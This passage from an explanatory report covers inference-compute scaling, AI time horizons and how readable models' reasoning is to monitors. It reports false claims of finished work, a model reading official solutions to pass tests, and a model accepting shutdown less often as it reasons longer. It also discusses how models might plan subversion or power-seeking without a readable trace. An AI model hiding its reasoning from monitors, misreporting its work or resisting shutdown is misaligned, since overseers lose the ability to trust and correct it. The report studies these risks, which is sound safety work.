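The UK's AI Security Institute had separately estimated about 30 minutes, based on mathematics problems alone. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings in December, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed about 6 minutes at most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks with its reasoning switched off than earlier models could, including some that require an immediate numerical answer.

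The bottom of the estimated range, 8 minutes, is already above the 7 minutes that *Think Fast* forecast for 2028. A rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken two to four years on the earlier trend, but it happened within months. GPT-5.5's interval overlaps with Astra's, so the two horizons alone don't prove a jump. The scores on identical questions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on imaginary benchmarks or on guesses about how long people take.

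Text without any reasoning in it can help too. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to calculate in parallel. They don't increase the number of steps it can perform one after another, so they shouldn't help with a long enough sequence in a task like the five cups.

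### Must a long plan be written down?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that written reasoning offers an unusual opportunity for safety, because people can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that the method is imperfect and that the opportunity may not last. The limit on unwritten reasoning gives a reason to expect such signs in the text:

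1. A model can do only a short stretch of sequential reasoning inside the network.
2. A long or complicated plan needs more than that, so its intermediate results have to pass through text.
3. People, or other models working for them, can read and understand the text.
4. A model therefore can't work out a long plan without leaving a readable trace.

This claim is narrower than most arguments that a system is safe because of what it can't do. The model could still make the plan, but somebody could see the planning.

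Whether a model can work out a plan without writing its reasoning down depends on the plan. Ward and colleagues thought three minutes might be enough for some single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubted it was enough for complex reasoning about how to gain power over the long term. They expected 25 minutes to allow much more subversion, and estimates for Astra are already around that figure.

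Astra's horizon for planning may be much shorter than its overall horizon. It reached 17 seconds on Tower of London, a psychological test of planning in which the player rearranges balls on pegs. It also did poorly on Sudoku and KenKen, which require many steps that depend on each other. It did best in areas such as competition mathematics, where remembering known results and methods can replace some of the steps. A half-hour horizon in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that Astra can silently make a plan that would take a person half an hour. The puzzles are artificial, however, and nobody has measured the horizon for the kinds of plans that matter most to safety.

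A model also does new computation at every token, and a run may contain millions of tokens. But in a long plan, later reasoning has to build on earlier reasoning, and once that takes more sequential steps than the network has layers, it can continue only through text the model writes. That text includes an agent's commands and saved notes as well as its chain of thought, so someone who reads only the chain of thought could miss part of the plan.

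The limit is also likely to keep rising. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers lower perplexity whenever they improve a model's basic training, so they can raise the limit without trying to. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects more evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

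A model may need written reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning doesn't clearly explain the answer. A proof by He and colleagues shows that on sufficiently sequential tasks, a model needs the content of its chain of thought, but the proof holds even if no one can understand that content. Their experiments on open models are more encouraging. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did no harm, while shuffling its tokens did as much damage as erasing it, so the useful information was apparently in whole sentences, where a reader would look for it.

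On easier tasks, a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, and the text may leave out important parts of it. OpenAI tested how well a second model could infer facts about Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought alone. Astra scored worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when the chains were longer, as expected from the argument from depth.

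A long chain of thought doesn't necessarily mention every influence on the answer, particularly one that doesn't require a long calculation. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. This changed Astra's answers, but the reasons given in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the opinion.

Some recent models are also better at controlling their written reasoning when asked to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that this ability was low in all the leading models it examined. Six months later, the company found that Astra had significantly more control. According to 凤凰网科技, the AI Security Institute found a similar improvement in recent models, although they still had trouble keeping specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. Long plans are therefore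 still harder to leave out of the written reasoning than short ones.

The argument also assumes that a model gains depth only by writing tokens. Whether this is true depends on the model's architecture. A looped transformer sends the data through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If a 60-layer network ran all its layers four times, each token would get 240 steps instead of 60, with no extra text to read. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer and says that such changes can further increase what a model can work out without writing.

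In theory, a fixed number of loops raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the network still has a constant depth and the same theorems apply at a longer input length. A model would not have this limit if it repeated its loop for as long as a problem required, or if it fed its internal numbers back to the bottom layer instead of a token. Either kind of model could work through a long plan without writing any of it down.

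The case for reading a model's reasoning therefore has to be made again for each new model, using its measured horizon and what its developer knows about its architecture. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AI Security Institute's December report, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among those who asked developers to evaluate and report how readable their models' reasoning is. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers make that report to the EU's AI Office, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

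## How much more can AI systems solve with a larger budget?

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to try the task again. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs don't influence each other, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Here 1 − p is the chance that one run fails, and multiplying it by itself k times gives the chance that all of them fail. A few values show how much repetition can do:

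| Chance of success in one run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If an agent has probability p of solving a task in one run, it needs roughly 0.69/p runs to have an even chance of solving it. That is 69 runs if p is 1 percent, and about ten times as many if p is ten times smaller.

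Benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones, so their average scores typically rise steadily as compute multiplies. Suppose a benchmark has one task from each row of the table. Its average score is 14 percent with one run per task, 36 percent with ten, 61 percent with a hundred and 85 percent with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 22 to 25 points, although no single task improves so steadily.

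The formula assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent a hundred times and keep the version that passes, but someone who asks for legal advice a hundred times has to choose among a hundred opinions. It also assumes that p is above zero. An agent that misunderstands the question in the same way every time will fail in all thousand runs.

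### What one longer run adds

Unlike separate runs, a longer run lets an agent build on what it has already done. The agent can explore a large program before changing it, check whether a change worked, and fix whatever didn't.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. Without checking, an average of one run in 1,024 succeeds, so the agent would need about 10,000 steps on average to complete a correct run. If it can test each step and redo only the ones that fail, it needs 20 steps on average, plus the tests. For a twenty-step task, the average rises to about 20 million steps without checking, but only to 40 steps plus the tests with it.

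The second method depends on tests that reveal mistakes. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 summary of its work on inference compute, reports that the gains appear strongest in programming, hacking and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from errors. They may be weaker where feedback is late, noisy or missing.

A larger budget also helps only if the agent keeps working. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) introduces a benchmark of long tasks in 200 ordinary software applications, which an agent operates through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Many of the tasks take over 500 steps. The best model tested passed 27.5 percent of the tasks, and a common failure was to stop early and claim that the work was finished. When a second model reviewed the work and pointed out what remained to be done, the pass rate of Gemini-3-Flash rose from 11.5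 to 14.0 percent. Some of what looks like a limit on ability is therefore the agent stopping before it has used its budget.

### The o1 curves of 2024

OpenAI drew wide attention to inference compute in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. One of OpenAI's charts showed o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in nearly a straight line as the model used more inference compute.

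The philosopher Toby Ord explained how to read such a chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such an axis means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of points gained from ten times the compute. If b is 20, going from 20 to 80 percent takes a thousand times as much compute. On an ordinary axis the same curve would rise quickly and then flatten out.

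Ord pointed out that exponentially growing costs are typical of brute force. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Their curves were also nearly straight between about 20 and 80 percent, as in the made-up benchmark above. The shape of o1's curve therefore couldn't show that the model was doing anything cleverer than repeated sampling, although Ord guessed that it was.

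Comparing models is also difficult if they have different budgets. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored far higher than o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. But at its highest setting, o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as o1 at its lowest, and each puzzle cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Since OpenAI never tested the two at the same cost, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the better model. Ord suggested plotting score against cost and looking for a curve that is steeper or levels off at a higher score. If the curve only moves to the left, the same results have become cheaper by a constant factor.

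Logarithmic returns are less of a problem when the starting cost is small. Raising spending from 10 cents to $100 is a thousandfold increase, but $100 is still cheap for work that would take an engineer a week.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues made the kind of comparison Ord had asked for. Their main experiment tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They ran all six models on five benchmarks with the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. They also added earlier results from two sets of hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

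| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Usual budget per run (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work done by typing commands | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
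| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Health advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Capture the flag | Short hacking exercises | 71 | not compared | 50 million | not compared |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | not compared | 100 million | not compared |

The last column gives the gain from the usual budget to the largest one, averaged over the six models. Where evaluators have used a range of budgets, the team measured the gain from the top of that range.

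The two large gains are uncertain. They varied by more than 10 points in either direction. One FrontierMath problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain on that benchmark is only about one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training. Humanity's Last Exam has more questions, but its usual budget was so small that its largest budget was 78 times bigger.

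The gains are small for different reasons. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On the two software benchmarks, evaluators already allow millions of tokens, and some models were still improving at the largest budget.

These results come from one simple scaffold. Every model could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and nobody adapted the method to a particular benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat the gains as a lower bound on what a larger budget can achieve. The study also ends before GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since the summer.

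### Answering again, with and without feedback

An agent in these tests could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A separate model ended the run if at least three answers in a row meant the same thing. In one condition, the agent learned after each answer whether it was right, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

Letting agents answer again helped on all five benchmarks, even though they often had no feedback. From the first answer to the best one, scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

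Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25 points when the agent knew which ones were wrong and 9 when it didn't. Agents kept improving there for 12 or 13 submissions, compared with about three on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, agents with feedback made 90 percent of their gains within five submissions, while those without it took up to 14.

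Whether a real user can expect such gains depends on whether the work provides feedback. A programmer's tests provide much the same feedback, as does software that checks mathematical proofs. Someone with a hard question about ancient history usually has no way to tell the agent that its earlier answers were wrong. The 11.9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam combines results with and without feedback. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

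### Why the institute also reports a gain of 25 percent

AISI's July summary reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 percent, which seems to contradict the small software gains.

The two figures cover different parts of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues measured the remaining gains above 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and above 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The institute started from 1 million, which is near the bottom of the usual range for both. Agents make most of their progress on either benchmark in the first several million tokens, and after that the curve is nearly flat.

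An evaluator who uses 1 million tokens would therefore miss a large part of what these models can do, while one who uses 16 million would miss very little. Both budgets appear in published results for SWE-Bench Pro, so two models' scores may differ partly because their budgets did.

The 25 percent could be a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. If the score after 10 million tokens was 65 percent, the score after 1 million would have been 52 percent with a relative increase or 40 percent with a gain in percentage points. The explanation above works for either.

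### What newer models do with the extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to separate three of the ways a newer model can score higher. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

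Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The increase was largest in mathematics and hacking, where it came mostly from harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Newer models were also more efficient on four benchmarks, where they used fewer tokens, but there was no clear change in efficiency on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

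Average efficiency can be misleading because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve, and found much the same pattern. The institute also reports that even when the average rises, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Most of the progress in this period thus came from solving more tasks when given enough tokens. At a small budget, an old and a new model can look similar because neither has enough tokens to finish the hard tasks, so the difference between them appears only at a larger budget.

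A puzzle from late 2026 may have the same explanation. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text before they learn to reason at length. Text prediction had improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, yet two broad capability indices showed no such jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Progress in that skill could raise benchmark scores even when text prediction barely improves.

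METR presents this as a hypothesis. It fits the results on reach and an observation by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that Techkoll also reports. Kaplan observed that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, greatly increased the abilities of Anthropic's models but hardly changed how well they predict text.

### One long run or ten short ones?

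To compare serial with parallel scaling, McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their existing runs, dividing the total budget among one, two, five or ten of them. A group of runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task. At the largest total budget for each benchmark, the results were as follows:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better (tokens) |
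|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs did much better on the two question-answering benchmarks. Starting a question over loses little, since the agent has no half-finished program or partly explored network to abandon. The other three benchmarks require a lot of work before an agent can succeed at all, so a tenth of the total budget isn't enough unless that total is very large.

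By the repeated-sampling formula, if the models had a 42 percent chance of answering each question on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, ten independent runs would include a correct answer 99.5 percent of the time. The actual figure was 61 percent. The smaller budget of each run may explain part of the gap, but most of it must come from questions that the models repeatedly answer wrong.

Parallel runs have become less useful as models have improved. The newer models gained less from them on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. These models make better use of a long run, so they lose more when the budget is split.

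The figures for ten runs are also the most optimistic, since they depend on someone identifying the successful run. That is reasonable to expect for software with tests, but less so for HealthBench, because a run counted as successful if its best answer scored above 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a patient with ten answers doesn't know which one a panel of doctors would prefer.

### From two hours to fourteen

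A larger budget also lengthens a model's time horizon, since longer tasks generally take more tokens. AISI estimated that on its capture-the-flag exercises, the best models of mid-2026 had an 80 percent horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

So 20 times as many tokens gave 7 times the horizon. If the horizon h grows as a power of the budget B, so that h is proportional to B^γ, then

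γ = log 7 ÷ log 20 ≈ 0.65.

Ten times the tokens would then multiply the horizon by 10^0.65, or about 4.5. Doubling the horizon would take nearly three times the tokens. The horizon of one recent model that the institute singled out rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range, which implies a factor of about 4 for every tenfold increase in tokens.

Two budgets are enough to calculate an exponent but not to test whether the relationship is a power law. The upper figure, a horizon of 14 hours, is also less certain than the lower one because it extrapolates beyond the longest task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In May, the institute considered it impossible to calculate horizons without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, because the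 newest models succeeded at almost everything. The July estimate came from a different statistical fit that accounted for the token limits.

Progress also appeared faster with a larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The institute had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double every 2.9 months.

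AI systems cannot solve some tasks at all until the budget is large enough. About 8 percent of the hacking exercises needed at least 10 million tokens. The institute estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Such thresholds are easy to miss in an average score, and they matter for deciding how large a budget a test of dangerous capabilities should allow.

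### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

AISI also examined how the number of tokens a task needs depends on how long the task takes a person. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, the institute compared the human time with the fewest tokens used in a successful run. Longer tasks needed more tokens, and the institute describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. In its examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions.

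The examples don't fit the exponent if it means that tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person an hour would then use at most 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute. If the one-minute task used thousands of tokens, the hour-long task would use hundreds of thousands, not millions.

They fit much better if the exponent applies the other way round, so that human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. The tokens then grow as human time to a power between 1.0 and 1.43, which is 1 ÷ 0.7. Suppose a one-minute task costs 5,000 tokens. The possible exponents for tokens then give these results:

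| Human time | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.43 | AISI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 million | millions |
| 20 hours | 0.7 million | 6 million | 125 million | at least 30 million for The Last Ones |
| 1 week (168 hours) | 3 million | 50 million | 2.6 billion | billions |

All the institute's figures are higher than those in the column for an exponent of 1.0. The Last Ones implies an exponent of about 1.2 for tokens as a function of time, or 0.8 for time as a function of tokens, which is within the published range. The cyber horizons have an exponent of 0.65 for time as a function of tokens, which is close to the range.

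The published exponent therefore most likely describes human time as a function of tokens. Some doubt remains because the institute's graph plots tokens against human time, which would normally suggest the opposite. The examples also involve more tokens than even the more likely reading predicts. If a week means 40 working hours, an exponent of 1.43 gives about 340 million tokens rather than billions.

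On this reading, doubling the length of a task requires 2 to 2.7 times as many tokens. Token use would grow far faster if agents searched through every possible plan, so they evidently rely on subgoals and learned judgement.

The relationship is a rough guide at best. It covers only tasks that some agent solved within its budget. Tasks that needed more tokens are missing, so the true increase may be steeper. Individual tasks also vary a good deal around the trend. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty, as Fithian found for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

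Better models can also need fewer tokens for the same task. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking exercises, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, in every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. If each hour of human work required "millions" of tokens, these exercises would have needed several times as many.

At the other extreme, Epoch AI's MirrorCode test requires a model to rebuild an existing program from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would have taken an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not. A billion tokens would cost $4,000 at the price given earlier for text written by Kimi K2.6. Providers usually charge less for text that an agent rereads, which makes up most of its tokens, so even a budget this large can cost less than the engineer.

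### Time horizons in late 2026

METR's estimates of time horizons have risen quickly and become less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50 percent horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95 percent interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take that estimate literally, because the benchmark had few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses.

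METR (2026) had already tried to deal with the shortage in January by enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But models soon solved most of these as well, and the estimates began to depend more on the statistical modelling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

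In November, METR introduced longer and harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours.

Given the doubling time, ten times the tokens would lengthen the horizon as much as about eight months of progress in models, if the exponent from the cyber tests also held for METR's software tasks. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks and the success rates differ, but it suggests that budgets matter when comparing models released a few months apart.

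The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than others. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

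More seriously, the time horizons may not apply outside tests. Models did much worse on the new METR tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

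The writer Ramez Naam thinks a larger budget makes an enormous difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For the best model on 1 September, Naam calculated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

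Naam converted the 26.7 hours from an index of many benchmarks; METR did not measure it. It looks too high for an 80 percent horizon, since METR's figure in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success. In the models that Kwa and colleagues studied, 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, which would put the 80 percent horizon here between 4.5 and 7 hours. That is still 20 to 35 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure.

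Some of the remaining difference may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. But much of it is to be expected from how inference scaling works. Benchmark tasks have a clear goal and an automatic check. In ordinary research, an agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, so more attempts and longer runs are likely to help it less.

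## When does more computation stop helping?

A thousand attempts at a task may include a correct one, but someone still has to identify it. Extra compute can also be wasted when the agent lacks a fact it needs, replaces a right answer with a wrong one, gives up early or waits for slow tools. The capability curve flattens in much the same way in all these cases, but the remedies differ.

### Finding the right answer among many

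In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model solved 15.9 percent of a set of software problems with one sample per problem and 56 percent with 250. Tests identified the working solutions. For problems without such tests, the researchers chose answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a network that scores them. Both methods levelled off after several hundred samples, even though further samples included correct answers to more problems.

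Voting levels off because it selects the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20 percent of its samples and gives one particular wrong answer in 30 percent. Ten samples will include the correct answer 89 percent of the time, but the wrong answer is the most likely to win a vote, and its chance of winning rises with more samples.

A checker that judges each answer separately has a different weakness. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the model is right in a fraction p of its samples, then

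share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

Drawing more samples doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 92 percent of the time if each sample has a 10 percent chance of being correct, but only 9 percent of the time if that chance is 0.1 percent. Repeated sampling can help most on hard problems, but those also require the most accurate checker.

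On some benchmarks, agents score lower when only their first or last answer counts than when their best answer counts. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model used to pick the best of several answers recovered much of that loss. The loss was largest on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. There was no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents kept their correct answers.

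### Missing feedback and missing facts

HealthBench is also the clearest case of a flat curve, with scores barely rising after the first 16,000 tokens. The lack of a way to test medical advice seems to explain little of this, because even agents that learned their score after each answer gained only 0.5 points beyond that budget, compared with 0.1 for the others. Most of the useful revisions came early, presumably within the first 16,000 tokens. After that, an agent may not be able to tell, even from its score, what its advice leaves out. Feedback made far more difference on Humanity's Last Exam, so its value depends on how well the agent can use it.

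Some questions depend on a fact that the model never learned, and more reasoning won't supply it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped little on such questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues gave their agents no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam, so the agents couldn't look anything up. With a search tool, the agents might have used the same tokens to find new information.

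### Errors that accumulate

Longer tasks offer more opportunities to fail. Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured in human working time. If H is the agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

success(t) = 2^(−t/H).

An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks should therefore complete a quarter of eight-hour tasks. The table shows completion rates for H = 4 hours, along with the rates if the agent gets ten independent runs or if it repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes.

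| Task length | One run | At least one success in ten runs | One run, 90% of mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | almost 100% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 94% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 48% | 76% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

Ten runs help a great deal with an eight-hour task but hardly at all with a 40-hour one. If the agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its failure rate falls to a tenth and its horizon becomes ten times longer. Under this model, a larger budget helps with long tasks mainly if the agent can use it to check its work.

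Real agents fit the model only roughly. It predicts an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a quarter to a sixth. It also predicts about an even chance of success on every task as long as the 50 percent horizon, but GPT-5's results on such tasks are very uneven. Much of the drop in success on longer tasks therefore comes from a larger share of them being hard.

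The AI Security Institute's results on hacking exercises are even harder to reconcile with a fixed failure rate, because the best models' horizons grew about sevenfold with a larger token budget. In many of the failures at the smaller budget, the agents evidently ran out of tokens or made mistakes they could have fixed with more tokens.

### Can a model think too long?

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. The simplest is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside some irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning got longer. It tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt.

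In another task, models predicted grades from students' habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but with more reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including a few example students with their actual grades in the prompt largely fixed this.

OpenAI's o3 was harder to distract but had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes, because it applied the solutions to those paradoxes. It did better when the researchers added enough irrelevant text to hide the resemblance.

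Gema and colleagues asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also let models reason freely and ranked five answers to each question by length. Some of the steepest declines appeared in the ranked answers. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent as its reasoning got longer. But a model that is already confused may write more, so long reasoning can be a result of failure as well as a cause. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 showed no such fall, but Opus 4 did get worse. The Opus 4 result is better evidence that longer reasoning can itself lower accuracy.

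The researchers designed these tasks to produce the effect. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning can also change behaviour. As reasoning length increased, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent, while for o3 it rose from 72 to 76 percent. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

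Many developers now let users set a model's reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the settings of eight recent models. The models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but on a later version of TerminalBench, every model failed some task at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed at the next setting down but failed eight it had solved there, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

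Chance could explain these losses, because the researchers ran each agent task only once per setting. If a model solves a task half the time at both settings, it will solve it at the lower one and fail at the higher one in a quarter of such comparisons. Sun and colleagues also analysed a benchmark with four runs per setting and found that models still lost tasks, but at rates comparable to chance. The study therefore shows that a single run at high effort can fail where one at lower effort succeeded, but not that the extra thinking caused the failure.

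The extra cost is much clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest, and it made about twice as many model calls. Agents generally devoted a larger share of their work to verification at higher settings, though their checks didn't always test the right thing. In one task, Sol reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the official test for it.

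SWE-Bench Pro also made effort look more useful than it was, because the project history supplied with a task could contain the official solution. Sol read that solution in 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the highest, and its success rate rose from 61 to 77 percent. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59 percent of tasks at both settings. The sample was only 44 tasks, and some other models still improved with more effort, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5 to 70.5 percent.

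If a reliable test is available, a user can start at the lowest effort and try the highest only after a failure. On TerminalBench, this gave Sol a success rate of 88.6 percent, compared with 83 percent when always using the highest effort, and cost 17 percent less. Part of the benefit comes from having a second attempt. On the benchmark with repeated runs, two attempts at high effort did slightly better than one at low and one at high (79.9 versus 76.8 percent), but cost $6.04 per task instead of $3.80.

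Other recent results are mixed. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms from images, higher effort raised Sol's score from 59.5 to 74 percent and lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5 to 8 percent. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where agents played the video game League of Legends in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low and medium effort and 6 at high effort. The game continues while an agent thinks, so delay may explain the drop, but the experiment couldn't separate the effect of delay from other effects of effort, and a difference of three tasks is small.

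### When is a fresh start better than a long run?

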